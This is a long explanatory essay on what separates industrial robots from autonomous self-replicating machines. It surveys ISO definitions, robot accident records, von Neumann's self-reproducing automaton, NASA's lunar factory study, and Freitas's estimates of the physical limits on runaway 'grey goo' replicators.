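# What separates an industrial robot from an autonomous self-replicating machine

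## What an industrial robot can do and what a self-replicating machine would need

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable arm or similar manipulator that carries out set tasks in a prepared workplace, such as welding car bodies, loading presses or stacking boxes. Factories use millions of them. A self-replicating machine would make a working copy of itself, and the copy could make further copies. Living cells and some computer programs replicate, but self-replicating machines of metal and plastic exist mostly as theory, designs and partial demonstrations.

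Several separate capabilities distinguish an autonomous self-replicating machine from an industrial robot: moving around, finding energy and materials, storing a description of itself, making parts, working without supervision, and choosing its own tasks. A machine can have one of these without the others, and the danger it poses depends a good deal on which one it has.

### The arm in its cell

The usual definition of an industrial robot comes from *Robotics* (2021), the International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary standard, ISO 8373. It describes the robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator, programmable in three or more axes", for automation in an industrial setting. An axis is roughly a joint that turns or slides under program control. The base may be fixed to the floor or mounted on a mobile platform. The definition covers the arm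 with its motors, the controller and the means of programming, but not the tool at the end of the arm. The tool, such as a welding gun, and the task program belong to the larger "industrial robot system". An industrial robot therefore does no useful work until someone attaches a tool and writes a program for it.

Workers in a car plant program a robot mostly by showing it what to do. According to the *Technical Manual* of OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, a trained worker teaches the arm its task with a hand-held control unit called a teach pendant. During teaching, the arm moves at no more than 250 millimetres a second, and only while the worker holds a switch in its middle position. The controller then replays the taught positions at working speed. A draft revision of the vocabulary, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), distinguishes this task program from the underlying control program, which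 defines what the robot can do. Only the manufacturer can modify the control program after installation.

During automatic operation, people normally stay outside a fence with interlocked gates, or behind light curtains and pressure-sensitive mats, and in most set-ups the arm goes into a safe state when somebody enters. The cell also makes the work possible. As OSHA points out, the arm's movements are predictable if the workpiece and surroundings stay constant, so clamps and conveyors present every car body in the same position. Murashov and colleagues, whose sales data ran to 2014, described most industrial robots as unaware of their surroundings. Cameras, force sensors and adaptive software have since reduced this limitation, and collaborative robots now share a space with workers and slow down or stop when someone comes close.

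The arm depends on outside sources for electricity, parts, repairs and, with many grippers, compressed air. An older OSHA directive describes a "corrective maintenance worker", normally present whenever the robots run, who adjusts speeds, corrects grips and frees jams. Automation has reduced this work but not eliminated it. A contributor to *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, recalled an employer that had tried for more than a decade to automate production fully. Its machining cells often ran untouched for six hours or more, but some still needed frequent attention. This is one person's recollection, but accident records also suggest that robots need human attention. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, identified 41 deaths, 24 of which happened while someone was maintaining the robot. Where the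 records specified the kind of maintenance, it was mostly unjamming, troubleshooting or cleaning a sensor.

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, reported in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that a record 5 million industrial robots were in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and over twice as many as seven years earlier. China accounted for 59% of the year's installations. The federation uses the ISO definition, as it explains in *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways*, and its count of robots in use is a year-end estimate based on data from nearly all suppliers. Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark* reports that 16% of new robots went to welding and soldering and 59% to handling materials and tending other machines.

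### Two senses of autonomy

ISO defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention", and counts some degree of it as part of being a robot, so even a welding arm has a little. Someone other than the robot decides what the intended tasks are. Even in the 2025 draft's "autonomous mode", at the top of the scale, the robot carries out an "assigned mission" without direct human intervention.

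Operational autonomy means working for a time without human intervention and choosing how to do a task that someone else has set. A self-driving car has this kind of autonomy when a passenger tells it to go to the airport and its software chooses the lane, the speed, when to brake and perhaps a detour around a traffic jam.

Goal-setting autonomy is the ability to choose or change goals, and in this example only the passenger has it. Halfway to the airport, she may decide to miss her flight and spend the day at the sea. A car with goal-setting autonomy could make that kind of decision itself and drive her to the coast against her wishes.

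A malfunction or unexpected movement is not evidence that a robot sets its own goals. OSHA describes a case in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled that the robot could restart, and the arm struck the worker as it resumed its programmed path. The accident happened because safeguards were missing.

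Operational autonomy comes in degrees, which ISO suggests judging by the quality of decision-making and the independence from people. It gets harder to distinguish from goal-setting as tasks get broader. A machine told to "weld these twelve points" has no goals to choose, but one told to "keep this factory profitable" has to choose a long series of intermediate goals.

### Making a copy and helping to make one

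A similar distinction applies to replication. Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler, two nanotechnology researchers, illustrated it with a blacksmith's tools in *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), which argues that useful factories can do without the more dangerous capabilities. A blacksmith can use a hammer, tongs and anvil to make a second set of tools, but the tools can't do this on their own. The smith supplies the iron, fuel, muscle and skill, and knows what a pair of tongs looks like.

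In autoproduction, a machine or tool set can be used to make its own duplicate, but only with substantial outside help. A blacksmith can use a hammer and anvil to make another hammer and anvil, for example. To self-replicate, the hammer and anvil would have to make the new set without the smith, and the new set would have to be able to do the same. An industrial robot that tightens bolts on other industrial robots is much closer to the blacksmith's hammer than to a living cell.

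A population of machines can double on schedule and still depend entirely on outside help. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, describes a proposal called exponential assembly, in which tiny robotic arms on two surfaces assemble more arms. Starting from one, the number of arms doubles repeatedly until they cover both surfaces or reach some other manufacturing limit. But the arms cannot make their own parts, which are produced by lithography, the patterning technique used to make chips, and their power and control signals also come from outside. Cutting off the supply stops the growth at once, so Freitas and Merkle consider the system inherently very safe.

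Whether a machine counts as self-replicating depends on what one counts as raw material, and the Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* uses this to argue that self-replication is next to worthless as a test of risk, whether of accident or abuse. It compares two versions of a nanofactory, a proposed desktop-scale factory that would build products from simple molecules. Version one takes in pressurised acetylene, makes tiny building blocks from it and assembles them into products. Version two takes in cassettes of finished blocks and only assembles them, which is perhaps a tenth of the work. A designer could plausibly build version two entirely out of such blocks, in which case it could copy itself. Version one would need roughly a hundred times as much mechanism to do the same. Both can make the same range of products, which would include version two but not version one.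 A government that wanted to bootstrap its way to full nanotechnology would still gain far more from version one, even though it cannot copy itself.

The argument is persuasive for abuse, where the concern is what people could build with a captured machine. It is weaker for accidents. Version two copies itself only as long as someone keeps buying cassettes, so it is fairly close to the blacksmith's tools, and the comparison is little help in judging a machine that gathers its own supplies. It does show that a yes or no answer to "can it copy itself?" leaves out too much. A fuller answer would also give the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that the system can supply, a quantity engineers call closure.

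### Five machines compared

The table sets a welding arm beside four other things that move, make or multiply. Its entries describe typical cases.

| | Mobility | Energy and material supply | Stored blueprint | Fabrication | Operational autonomy | Goal-setting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welding arm | None beyond its reach; base usually fixed | Power by cable; people and conveyors bring parts | None of itself, only a task program | Joins parts that others made | Low: replays a taught path | None |
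| 3D printer | None | Power by cable; people load the plastic | Can hold files for some of its own parts | Prints some of its parts, but no motors or chips, and does not assemble them | Low: finishes one print unattended | None |
| Self-driving car | High, on suitable roads | Charging or fuel from stations that people run | None of itself | None | High, within the conditions it can handle | None: a person gives the destination |
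| Computer worm | High, across networks | Uses computers and electricity that others pay for | Complete: its own code | Copies its code, makes no hardware | High: finds and infects new computers unaided | None: its author fixed what it does |
| Bacterium | Swims or drifts | Takes food and energy from its surroundings | Complete: its DNA | Builds an entire new cell | High: responds to food, heat and poisons | None in the sense used here |

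The last column is empty for all five entries, yet two of them replicate. A bacterium can cause an epidemic without planning to. Replication needs a blueprint, a way to carry it out and a source of supplies, none of which involves choosing goals. Machines could therefore multiply out of control without "wanting" anything.

Conversely, a machine can operate autonomously without being able to replicate itself. A self-driving car has a great deal of operational autonomy and mobility, but a thousand of them left alone for a year would not build another car.

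A computer worm can replicate by copying a file, without making any hardware, because its environment is already full of finished computers. The Morris worm of 1988 spread through the early internet this way. To replicate, a welding arm would also have to make hardware, because nothing in a car plant could become another welding arm through a file transfer alone.

### Why copying changes the scale of harm

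An industrial robot can kill, but only within its reach. In the first robot-related death in the United States, in 1979, an arm that retrieved parts in an automotive plant struck a worker and carried on with its task, and half an hour passed before anyone found the victim. Layne counted between seven and nine deaths in each five- or six-year span from 1992 to 2017, with no clear upward trend, while yearly installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. (He searched short written accounts for keywords, so he may have missed some cases.)

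Mobility does not change this much. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), an analysis of severe injury reports to OSHA from 2015 to 2022, found 54 accidents with stationary robots, which caused 66 injuries, and 23 with mobile robots, which caused 27. The stationary robots mostly severed fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, and the mobile ones broke legs and feet. In both groups, the average accident injured slightly more than one person.

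Copying removes this ceiling, because the number of machines no longer depends on how many someone built. If a population doubles in a time T, then after a time t a starting number N₀ has become

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

One machine becomes 1,024 after ten doublings and about a million after twenty. If each machine does a small, fixed amount of damage, the total damage grows by the same factor.

The world's stock of industrial robots has also more than doubled in seven years, so exponential growth alone is not the trouble. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile* gives the federation's figures more exactly, as almost 5.08 million in use and 603,000 installed in 2025. A rise of 9% means a net gain of about 420,000, which implies that roughly 180,000 old robots left service during the year. But customers ordered every new robot, and the stock would shrink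 if they stopped. Self-replicating machines would multiply without orders, so only removing them would keep their number down.

Removal covers breakdowns as well as deliberate destruction. Notes in Dercuano, an online collection on engineering, tie the growth rate of self-copying machines to the time one machine needs to build another and to how long the machines last. This can go into the formula. Let H be the time in which removal alone would halve the population. Then

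N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T − t/H)

and the population grows only if H is longer than T. Put another way, each machine must on average make more than one copy before something removes it. With steady rates that average is simply H divided by T.

Suppose 1,000 machines would double in number every 10 days if none broke down or were removed. If breakdowns and a clean-up crew would together halve the population every 5 days without any copying, each machine makes half a copy on average in its lifetime, and the population halves every 10 days. It falls to 125 after 30 days and about one after 100. If those losses would instead take 20 days to halve the population, each machine makes two copies on average, and the population doubles every 20 days. It reaches 32,000 after 100 days and more than a million after 200.

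Both cases assume that removal takes the same share of the machines whether there are a thousand or a million, but a real crew can destroy only a limited number a day. If the machines are durable and again double every 10 days when left alone, a crew that can destroy 50 a day will only match the rate of new copies at about 720 machines. The crew can eliminate a smaller population, but a larger one will keep growing despite its work. An outbreak that starts with 100 machines reaches 720 in about four weeks if nobody intervenes, so a crew that starts in the second week can clear it, while one that starts in the sixth cannot.

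## 1948–1982: The theory of self-reproducing machines and NASA's lunar factory

The growth formula assumes that a machine can build a complete working copy of itself. Until the late 1940s, nobody had shown in any detail how one could. The mathematician John von Neumann (1966) worked out an answer in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, published nine years after his death. His colleague Arthur Burks assembled the book from a poor transcript of lectures von Neumann gave in Illinois in December 1949 and an unfinished manuscript from 1952 and 1953.

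### Can a machine build its equal?

Living things produce others as complicated as themselves, and over evolutionary time their descendants have become far more complicated. A machine tool, by contrast, is more complicated than the things it makes. To produce a gear, it must contain in some form a full description of the gear and also the means of cutting one, so it seems that a maker must be more complicated than its product. If so, machines that built machines would get simpler with each generation.

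Von Neumann thought both observations were correct. He proposed that a machine needs some minimum number of parts to build its equal or better, and that with fewer it can only build simpler things. He guessed that this minimum was in the millions but admitted he had no good estimate.

Whether a machine replicates itself depends on what counts as a part, as with the two nanofactories. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) gives the extreme example of a working industrial robot in a row of others that are complete except for a fuse. The working robot plugs a fuse into its neighbour, and then there are two working robots.

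Von Neumann chose parts of intermediate size for his machine, because the problem of self-reproduction disappears if the parts are too large, and the designer gets lost in physics and chemistry if they are single atoms. In 1948 he described eight kinds of part to a small group of friends. Four of them handle signals. The others are a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts, a part that welds and a part that cuts. The machine floats on a surface among an unlimited supply of these parts, catches them as they drift past and tests each one to identify it. For example, a muscle contracts when it receives a signal, and a girder does nothing.

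### The constructor, the copier and the description

The machine has three units and a description, which is a chain of girders that works like a punched tape. A side girder stands for 1 and a missing one for 0. The constructor, A, reads the description of any machine and builds that machine from the floating parts. The copier, B, duplicates any description. The controller, C, switches the other two on and off at the right times.

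If φ(X) stands for the description of a machine X, the trick is to supply the three units with φ(A + B + C), a description of themselves. Copying then takes three steps:

1. C starts B, which duplicates the description.
2. C starts A, which follows one copy of the description as instructions and builds a second A + B + C.
3. C attaches another copy of the description to the new machine and cuts both loose.

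In the lectures, each machine can reproduce only once because B makes too few copies of the description. B uses up the original and makes two copies. A then uses up one copy while building, and the new machine gets the other, which leaves the parent with none. Only one machine at a time would be able to reproduce, so the total would rise by one per round instead of doubling. Burks notes that having B make three copies would fix this. In the later manuscript, A builds first, and B then makes the new machine's description without using up the parent's.

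The machine's description does not have to contain itself, because the machine can copy it separately. Suppose a workshop has to equip a second workshop exactly like it, including the instruction manual. The manual describes the benches, the tools and a photocopier, but not itself. The workers follow it to build the new workshop, then photocopy it and leave the copy there. If the manual had to describe its own pages, it would need extra pages for that, then more pages to describe the extra ones, and so on forever. The same photocopier can copy a manual of any length.

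*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes this in computing terms, calling the description interpreted data when A builds from it and uninterpreted data when B copies it. The argument is not circular, because von Neumann first defined A, B and C to work for any machine X, and only then chose A + B + C as X. Living cells turned out to divide the work in the same way. They read their DNA to make proteins and copy it in a separate process.

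B could in principle copy the machine itself instead of working from a description. Von Neumann advised against this because probing a working machine might activate some of its parts and change it during the inspection, whereas a description is static. He also suspected that direct copying would lead to logical paradoxes. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, Richard Laing later found a way round this. In his 1976 scheme, a machine builds a small analyser that moves over it and reports the type and position of each component, and the machine builds its duplicate from the report. Freitas and Gilbreath still recommended a stored description for real machines because it is simpler.

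The description can also cover a fourth unit, D, which has nothing to do with copying and might, for example, make bolts. The machine then produces another bolt-maker along with each copy of itself. A random error in the description of A, B or C will usually leave the offspring sterile. If the error is in the description of D, the offspring can still reproduce and pass on the altered D.

*Von Neumann and Natural Selection* argues that this kind of inherited variation was von Neumann's real aim and that he knew simpler ways to achieve replication alone. Later work supports the distinction. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, credits Christopher Langton with showing that a self-reproducing system does not have to be a universal constructor, which can build any machine from a description. A machine could therefore copy itself without being able to build anything else.

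The lectures gave only an outline. To make the theory rigorous, von Neumann took up a suggestion by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and replaced the floating parts with an endless grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. On this grid, a machine builds by sending signals that change the states of distant squares. Burks completed von Neumann's unfinished design in the book.

### What the surroundings supplied

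Von Neumann acknowledged that by assuming ready-made parts, "one has thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. He also put off the question of fuel, though he thought he might later add a battery as another kind of part. His machine needs no mine, smelter or power station because its surroundings already contain everything those would produce.

The first physical demonstrations relied on their surroundings even more. In the late 1950s the British geneticist Lionel Penrose made a set of plywood blocks with hooks and stood them in a row in a tray. When someone shakes the tray, single blocks bump into each other without catching. But if two blocks in the row are already hooked together, their tilt makes neighbouring blocks hook together into more pairs. The blocks can hook together in two ways, and the new pairs always match the first one. Penrose supplied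 the finished blocks, a tray that kept them in line and all the energy.

In 1958 the American chemist Homer Jacobson used a model railway to demonstrate replication. "Head" and "tail" carriages ran round a loop of track with sidings. Once a head and a tail stood together in one siding, they switched the track so that another head and tail ran into the next siding and formed a second train. The process repeated until the carriages or the sidings ran out. Jacobson supplied the motorised carriages, the track and the electric current. Freitas and Gilbreath count both models as machines that replicate, but only in highly specialised environments.

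In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proposed "artificial living plants" in *Scientific American*, machines that would take their materials from air, water and soil and their energy from sunlight. He wanted to start them on the seashore, where they could extract chemicals from seawater, and later generations might float on the ocean or occupy deserts. People would harvest them for their materials. Moore's plant is an early example of a free-range replicator, a still unbuilt kind of self-replicating machine that could get its materials and energy from an unprepared environment.

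Freitas and Gilbreath suggest measuring the difference by the length of the shortest program that can carry out the copying. They quote an estimate of about a million bits for von Neumann's grid machine, and they expected at most about a trillion for a factory that starts from raw lunar soil. Both figures are rough, and the first is for squares on a grid rather than physical parts. Still, the gap suggests how much of the work can be overlooked when a machine is assumed to have an unlimited stock of parts.

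### The lunar factory

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recounts that by the late 1970s popular writers had spread the idea of self-replicating robots, and that the idea had "acid-tongued opponents as well as supporters". In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education brought researchers to the University of Santa Clara for about ten weeks to study automation in space. One team proposed a lunar factory that could build more factories, because human workers on the Moon would be costly and in danger.

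The best-known version starts with a "seed" of 100 tonnes, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. Over one working year, robots would unpack it into a disc 120 metres across, under a roof of solar cells. The table gives the team's estimates of the seed's contents, as Freitas and Gilbreath published them.

| Part of the seed | Task | Estimated mass in tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | Help the mobile robots find their position | 1 |
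| Five paving robots | Melt soil into basalt slabs with focused sunlight | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul and level soil | 4.4 |
| Chemical plant | Separates minerals and extracts elements, partly with hydrofluoric acid | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication | Casts parts in moulds and finishes some with lasers | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly | Stores, moves and joins parts, and repairs machines | 6.1–7.2 |
| Central computer | Directs the whole factory | 2.2 |
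| Solar canopy | Supplies electricity | 22 |
| Total | | 63–146 |

The team chose a replication time of one year as a reasonable target rather than calculating it. They then estimated how large each subsystem must be to make 100 tonnes of the factory's own components in that time. The estimated total spans a wide range that includes 100 tonnes. Freitas and Gilbreath call the numbers crude estimates and the design a proof of principle. The team did not check whether the seed could make every one of its parts, a job they expected to take tens of thousands of working hours.

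If each factory built one copy of itself per working year, the number of factories would double every working year. The first working year would be spent unpacking, so after ten there would be 512 factories, which together could make 51,200 tonnes a year. The team's growth table has two calendar years for each working year, presumably because solar-powered machines would stand idle during the two-week lunar nights, so the number of factories would double every two calendar years.

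The team also calculated a faster schedule in which all the existing factories cooperate to build each new one. Output on this schedule exceeds a million tonnes a year after ten working years. The formula allows only half a year for the second factory, although a single factory has to build it, so these figures run about a working year early. Either schedule would eventually slow for lack of space, because a factory surrounded by others has no room to build a copy. Growth could then continue only at the edges unless the layout changed.

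To get there, the team proposed four phases of experiments on Earth. In Phase A, a robot arm would assemble a duplicate of itself from supplied parts, copy its program into the duplicate and switch it on. The duplicate would then have to do the same, which the team called the "Fertility Test". This phase is essentially von Neumann's machine, with its stock of parts. In Phase B, the robot would get extra parts and make other useful products too. In Phase C, it would get only bars, ingots and sheets of metal, and in Phase D only soil and ore. The team expected the last two phases to be much harder, because every machine that makes parts has parts of its own that must also be made.

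### Who would control it

NASA's abstract of the team's chapter, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), describes the factory as "remotely controlled", but the detailed designs are for fully autonomous operation, partly because the team considered this the harder technical problem. The factory would be autonomous only in its operation, since people would decide what it should make.

Freitas and Gilbreath list several ways to keep people more closely involved. Workers on Earth could operate the machines directly, with the lunar computer only passing on their commands. The computer could handle routine work under human supervision, or people could live in the factory and help it reproduce. In one of the autonomous designs, a central computer would run its own factory and direct the new copies until they could take over. People outside could override it at any time. Each factory in that design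 would build three copies and then switch to making products. After three generations there would be 40 factories (1 + 3 + 9 + 27), and growth would stop.

The team recognised that replication could in principle get out of control. Freitas and Gilbreath write that a machine that copies both itself and its copying instructions could start an "explosive" process, and that such machines would tend to crowd out all others. They leave open, among other questions, when to switch machines off and whether surplus copies should wander about indefinitely.

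Von Neumann's account of errors shows a weakness in the override. A factory does not need a working off-switch to reproduce, so the switch belongs to unit D. If a copying error disabled the switch, the offspring could still reproduce, and all their descendants would also lack a working switch. A counter that stops each factory after three copies has the same weakness. Engineers could reduce the risk by checking each new description against a master copy, or by keeping something essential to copying under human control.

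### Closure and the last few per cent

The factory's closure determines whether people control something essential to it. The team divided closure into three kinds. A system has matter closure if it can obtain and shape all its materials and parts, energy closure if it can generate enough power in the right form, and information closure if it can direct the whole process itself. A system with all three still takes in sunlight and soil, but does so without human help.

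Suppose a 100 kg robot can make 95% of its own mass and people supply the rest. Each copy needs 5 kg of imported parts, so 1,000 copies need 5,000 kg, or 5 tonnes. For N copies of a machine with mass M and closure c by mass, the imports come to

N × M × (1 − c)

Relying on delivered parts greatly slows growth. Suppose the robots could double in number every week but received only 50 kg of parts a week, enough for ten copies at 5 kg each. One robot would become 16 after four weeks. The population would then grow by ten a week and reach 176 after 20 weeks, whereas unrestricted doubling would have produced more than a million. With 99% closure, the same deliveries would allow 50 copies a week, and the population would reach 764 in the same time. A stockpile would delay the limit. At 5 kg per copy, 5 tonnes of parts would let one robot double almost ten times before more parts were needed.

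Closure by mass can therefore be misleading. A 100-kilogram robot that lacks only a 100-gram set of chips has 99.9% closure but does not work without them. Freitas and Gilbreath report earlier studies that put achievable closure at 90 to 96%, though these studies covered space manufacturing, not full replication. Engineers call the remaining parts "vitamin parts". Typical examples are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little and are hard to make.

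A steel beam needs a furnace and a mould, which the factory has anyway. A chip needs extremely pure silicon and a long series of specialised machines, each with its own lenses, valves and sensors. Bearings need hard balls that are round to within a tiny fraction of a millimetre, and therefore need precise grinding and measuring equipment. Every machine added to close one gap can open several others. If each kind of part requires on average m new kinds for the machines that make it, a design with 1,000 kinds grows to

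1,000 × (1 + m + m² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − m)

The total is 2,000 kinds if m is 0.5, and 10,000 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends, and full closure is impossible. Human industry as a whole makes all its own machines, so a closed set exists, at least with people to run it. Freitas and Gilbreath did not know how small such a set could be. Electronics was a weak spot in their own design too. Their table of masses lists 3 tonnes for it in parentheses, and the lower total does not include them.

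Materials cause a similar problem. The team calculated how many kilograms of soil a factory must process for each kilogram of product. For a single element, this is the element's share of the product divided by its share of the soil and by the extraction efficiency, which they assumed was 93%. Lunar soil is 6.8% aluminium, so a machine that is 10% aluminium needs only 1.6 kg of soil per kilogram of machine to supply that metal. Copper makes up just 14.4 parts per million of the soil, so a machine that is 1% copper needs about 750 kg per kilogram. The lunar design avoids processing this much soil for copper by using aluminium wire insulated with spun basalt.

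The team compared three lists of ingredients in this way. Their own factory uses 18 elements and needs 45 kg of soil per kilogram of product for complete materials closure. A factory using American industry's mix of 84 elements would need 2,984 kg. For all three lists, 90% closure takes only 2 to 14 kg, so nearly all the digging is for the last 10%. Freitas and Gilbreath concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95% and ship the rest from Earth.

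## 1986–2003: The runaway replicator scenario and estimates of its limits

NASA's lunar factory would have weighed 100 tonnes and taken a working year to copy itself. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described a machine far too small to see that would copy itself in about 15 minutes. His idea also seemed to avoid the problem of vitamin parts. Carbon atoms are interchangeable, so a machine that builds with atoms would not need to grind ball bearings or polish lenses. Von Neumann had avoided atoms as too complicated, but Drexler thought a designer could handle the complexity.

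### One machine in a bottle

Drexler's proposed machine, the assembler, would build objects by holding reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded only where the designer wanted. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle quote his estimate of how long an assembler would take to copy itself. He put the whole system, including a simple computer, at fewer than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, a copy would take 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium needs to replicate in good conditions.

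He then imagined one such replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, so a single machine working alone could build 36 copies. But each copy also starts building, and the population doubles 36 times:

2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

These 69 billion machines would be barely visible. If the billion atoms in each are mostly carbon, the machines together would weigh about 1.4 milligrams. If they kept replicating, they would weigh more than a tonne after about 18 hours and more than the Earth on the second day. The chemicals in the bottle would run out long before that.

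Replication came to be seen as a catastrophic risk because of Drexler's warning about unconfined machines. He wrote that artificial "plants" could crowd out real ones, and that tough, omnivorous "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". They might be too tough, small and fast to stop, at least without preparation. This became known as the "grey goo" problem, though the machines need be neither grey nor gooey. The name was a reminder that replicators able to wipe out life might be less interesting than a single species of crabgrass. Drexler thought a simple laboratory accident could start the process.

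Writers had worried about runaway machines since the 1910s, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, but Drexler's book was the first to discuss safeguards for molecular machines.

### What the scenario takes for granted

The bottle example shows only how fast copying could go when somebody supplies the ingredients. Popular accounts soon left out this condition. Compute! (1987), a home-computer magazine, wrote that the first replicator would build its offspring in about 15 minutes "using air or mud".

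Drexler's passage assumes, without argument, several abilities that a machine would need to live on mud. To be omnivorous, it would have to break down wood, leaves, skin and soil bacteria, each a mixture of thousands of substances, and get both energy and materials from them. It would need full closure, since nobody would deliver missing elements. To be tough, it would have to survive rain, sunlight and organisms that tried to eat it. It would also have to travel, carry its own description, work without outside instructions and copy itself accurately enough for its descendants to do the same. It would have to be a free-range replicator with a great deal of operational autonomy, though it would not need to choose any goals.

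Bacteria do most of these things, so no law of nature rules them out, but no bacterium does all of them at once. Freitas (2000) points out in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* that the fastest-growing bacteria double in 15 to 20 minutes but can digest only certain foods and need the right temperature and acidity. He considered a machine that could eat everything very unlikely to arise by accident alone. In his view, somebody would have to work on it for a long time or deliberately run experiments to evolve general-purpose artificial life.

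### Carbon, wind and heat

Freitas, then a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made a first attempt to quantify the danger. "Ecophagy" is his word for the consumption of an ecosystem, and "biovorous" machines feed on living things.

He expected carbon-based machines to attack living things rather than rock. The Earth's crust is about 0.03% carbon by weight, and living matter about 23%. Rock also supplies very little energy. Its natural radioactivity yields less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, whereas the nanomachine designs of the time typically needed at least 100,000 watts.

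Freitas estimated that the smallest plausible biovorous machine would contain 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. All the world's living matter contains about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg of carbon. If nothing held them back, one machine and its copies would turn all of that carbon into machines in about 109 doublings, or three hours.

Travel time would also limit how fast replicators could spread around the world. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would need about a month to cover the globe from one starting point, but only six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced points. An attacker could therefore get round this limit by releasing replicators from many points, whereas a laboratory accident would have only one starting point.

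Shortages of materials could slow copying. Existing designs called for far more sulphur than living matter contains, and waiting for enough of it could make each copy take up to 41 times as long. Choosing materials carefully might avoid some of these delays.

Waste heat is harder to avoid. Freitas adopted Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of diamond-like machinery would release about 100 megajoules, roughly as much as burning 5 kg of wood. He calculated the heat from the last doubling, when half the world's living matter has already gone, as about 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more when it is warmer. The shortest time for the last doubling therefore depends on the temperature:

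t = E / (kT⁴ − S)

Here E is the heat released, T is the surface temperature in kelvins, k is 2.8 × 10⁷ watts per K⁴, and S is the 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts that arrive from the Sun. At 285 K, 4°C above the model's starting temperature, the Earth can lose about 10¹⁶ watts more than it gets from the Sun, roughly a thousand times the power humanity was using in 2000. Even so, the last doubling takes about 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 19 months. The table gives more of Freitas's results, converted from seconds. Its last column is for machines that waste a thousandth as much energy.

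| Warming | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 19°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 39°C | 7 weeks | 1 hour |
| 92°C (water boils) | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas concluded that ecophagy slow enough to warm the Earth by only 4°C, which he considered close to the threshold for immediate detection by climate scientists, would take about 20 months. Faster machines would give off more heat, so people would notice them sooner. Slower machines could escape notice, but plants would grow back as they worked. To outpace regrowth, the machines might have to consume between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter each year, and would need many years to finish.

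The 20-month estimate is less certain than it seems, because Freitas counts 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter, although by his own figures only 23% of that matter could become machines. Counting only the finished machines would shorten the estimate to about five months at the same warming, which would still leave time to notice the process.

A bigger uncertainty is how efficient the machines could be. Drexler thought nearly reversible chemistry might reduce waste heat to 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, in which case heat would hardly slow the machines. Freitas answered that no known design came close. Even after billions of years of evolution, living things use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they take from the air. Freitas also expected machines that could consume many kinds of material to be among the less efficient ones. This is reasonable for early designs,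 but it is a judgement about engineering rather than a physical limit.

### Plankton, dust and lichens

Freitas also considered machines that would multiply on something other than living matter and do their damage afterwards.

"Grey plankton", hypothetical self-replicating machines, would multiply on the seabed, using methane deposits and dissolved carbon dioxide, and then come ashore in huge numbers. The sea holds more than ten times as much carbon as all living things. But the machines would warm the water near the bottom, and ordinary instruments could detect them once their total mass worldwide reached about 20,000 tonnes, less than a billionth of the carbon available to them.

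"Grey lichens" would be made of silicon, aluminium and other elements from rock, and would run on sunlight. Even if they covered all the land, they would take about 2.6 years to match the mass of living matter. By then they would have converted the top centimetre of the continents.

"Grey dust" would leave the least time to respond. These machines would float in the air, take carbon from carbon dioxide and use sunlight for energy. Their number would double quickly until they began to shade one another, then grow at a steady rate. Freitas calculated that they could block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days, when existing instruments would detect them, and all direct sunlight after 2.0 days, leaving only about three and a half hours of warning. The calculation leaves out the time the dust takes to spread, so it fits an attack from many places better than an accident. More sensitive dust monitors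 might give an earlier warning, but somebody would have to develop them first.

His worst case is a deliberate attack in which machines multiply in secret, then stop copying and start destroying. Defenders have several advantages during the first phase. They can build their forces in advance, they do not have to replicate or hide, and disabling a machine generally takes less effort than building one. Defenders can hold the attackers' numbers steady if

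defenders' mass ≥ attackers' mass × (time to disable a machine / time to copy one)

For example, if the attackers copy themselves every 100 seconds and a defender can disable one every 10 seconds, the defenders need only a tenth of the attackers' mass. The clean-up crew faces the same problem, except that here the defenders are already in place. Once the attackers switch to destruction, preparation is the only advantage that remains in full.

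Freitas believed that vigilant monitoring would catch all these outbreaks early, but most of the defences he proposed are themselves nanomachines. Against grey dust, for instance, he proposed launching 88 kg of them from each of a million sites to sweep the air with fine nets. If an outbreak came before such defences existed, people could detect it but would have few ways to stop it.

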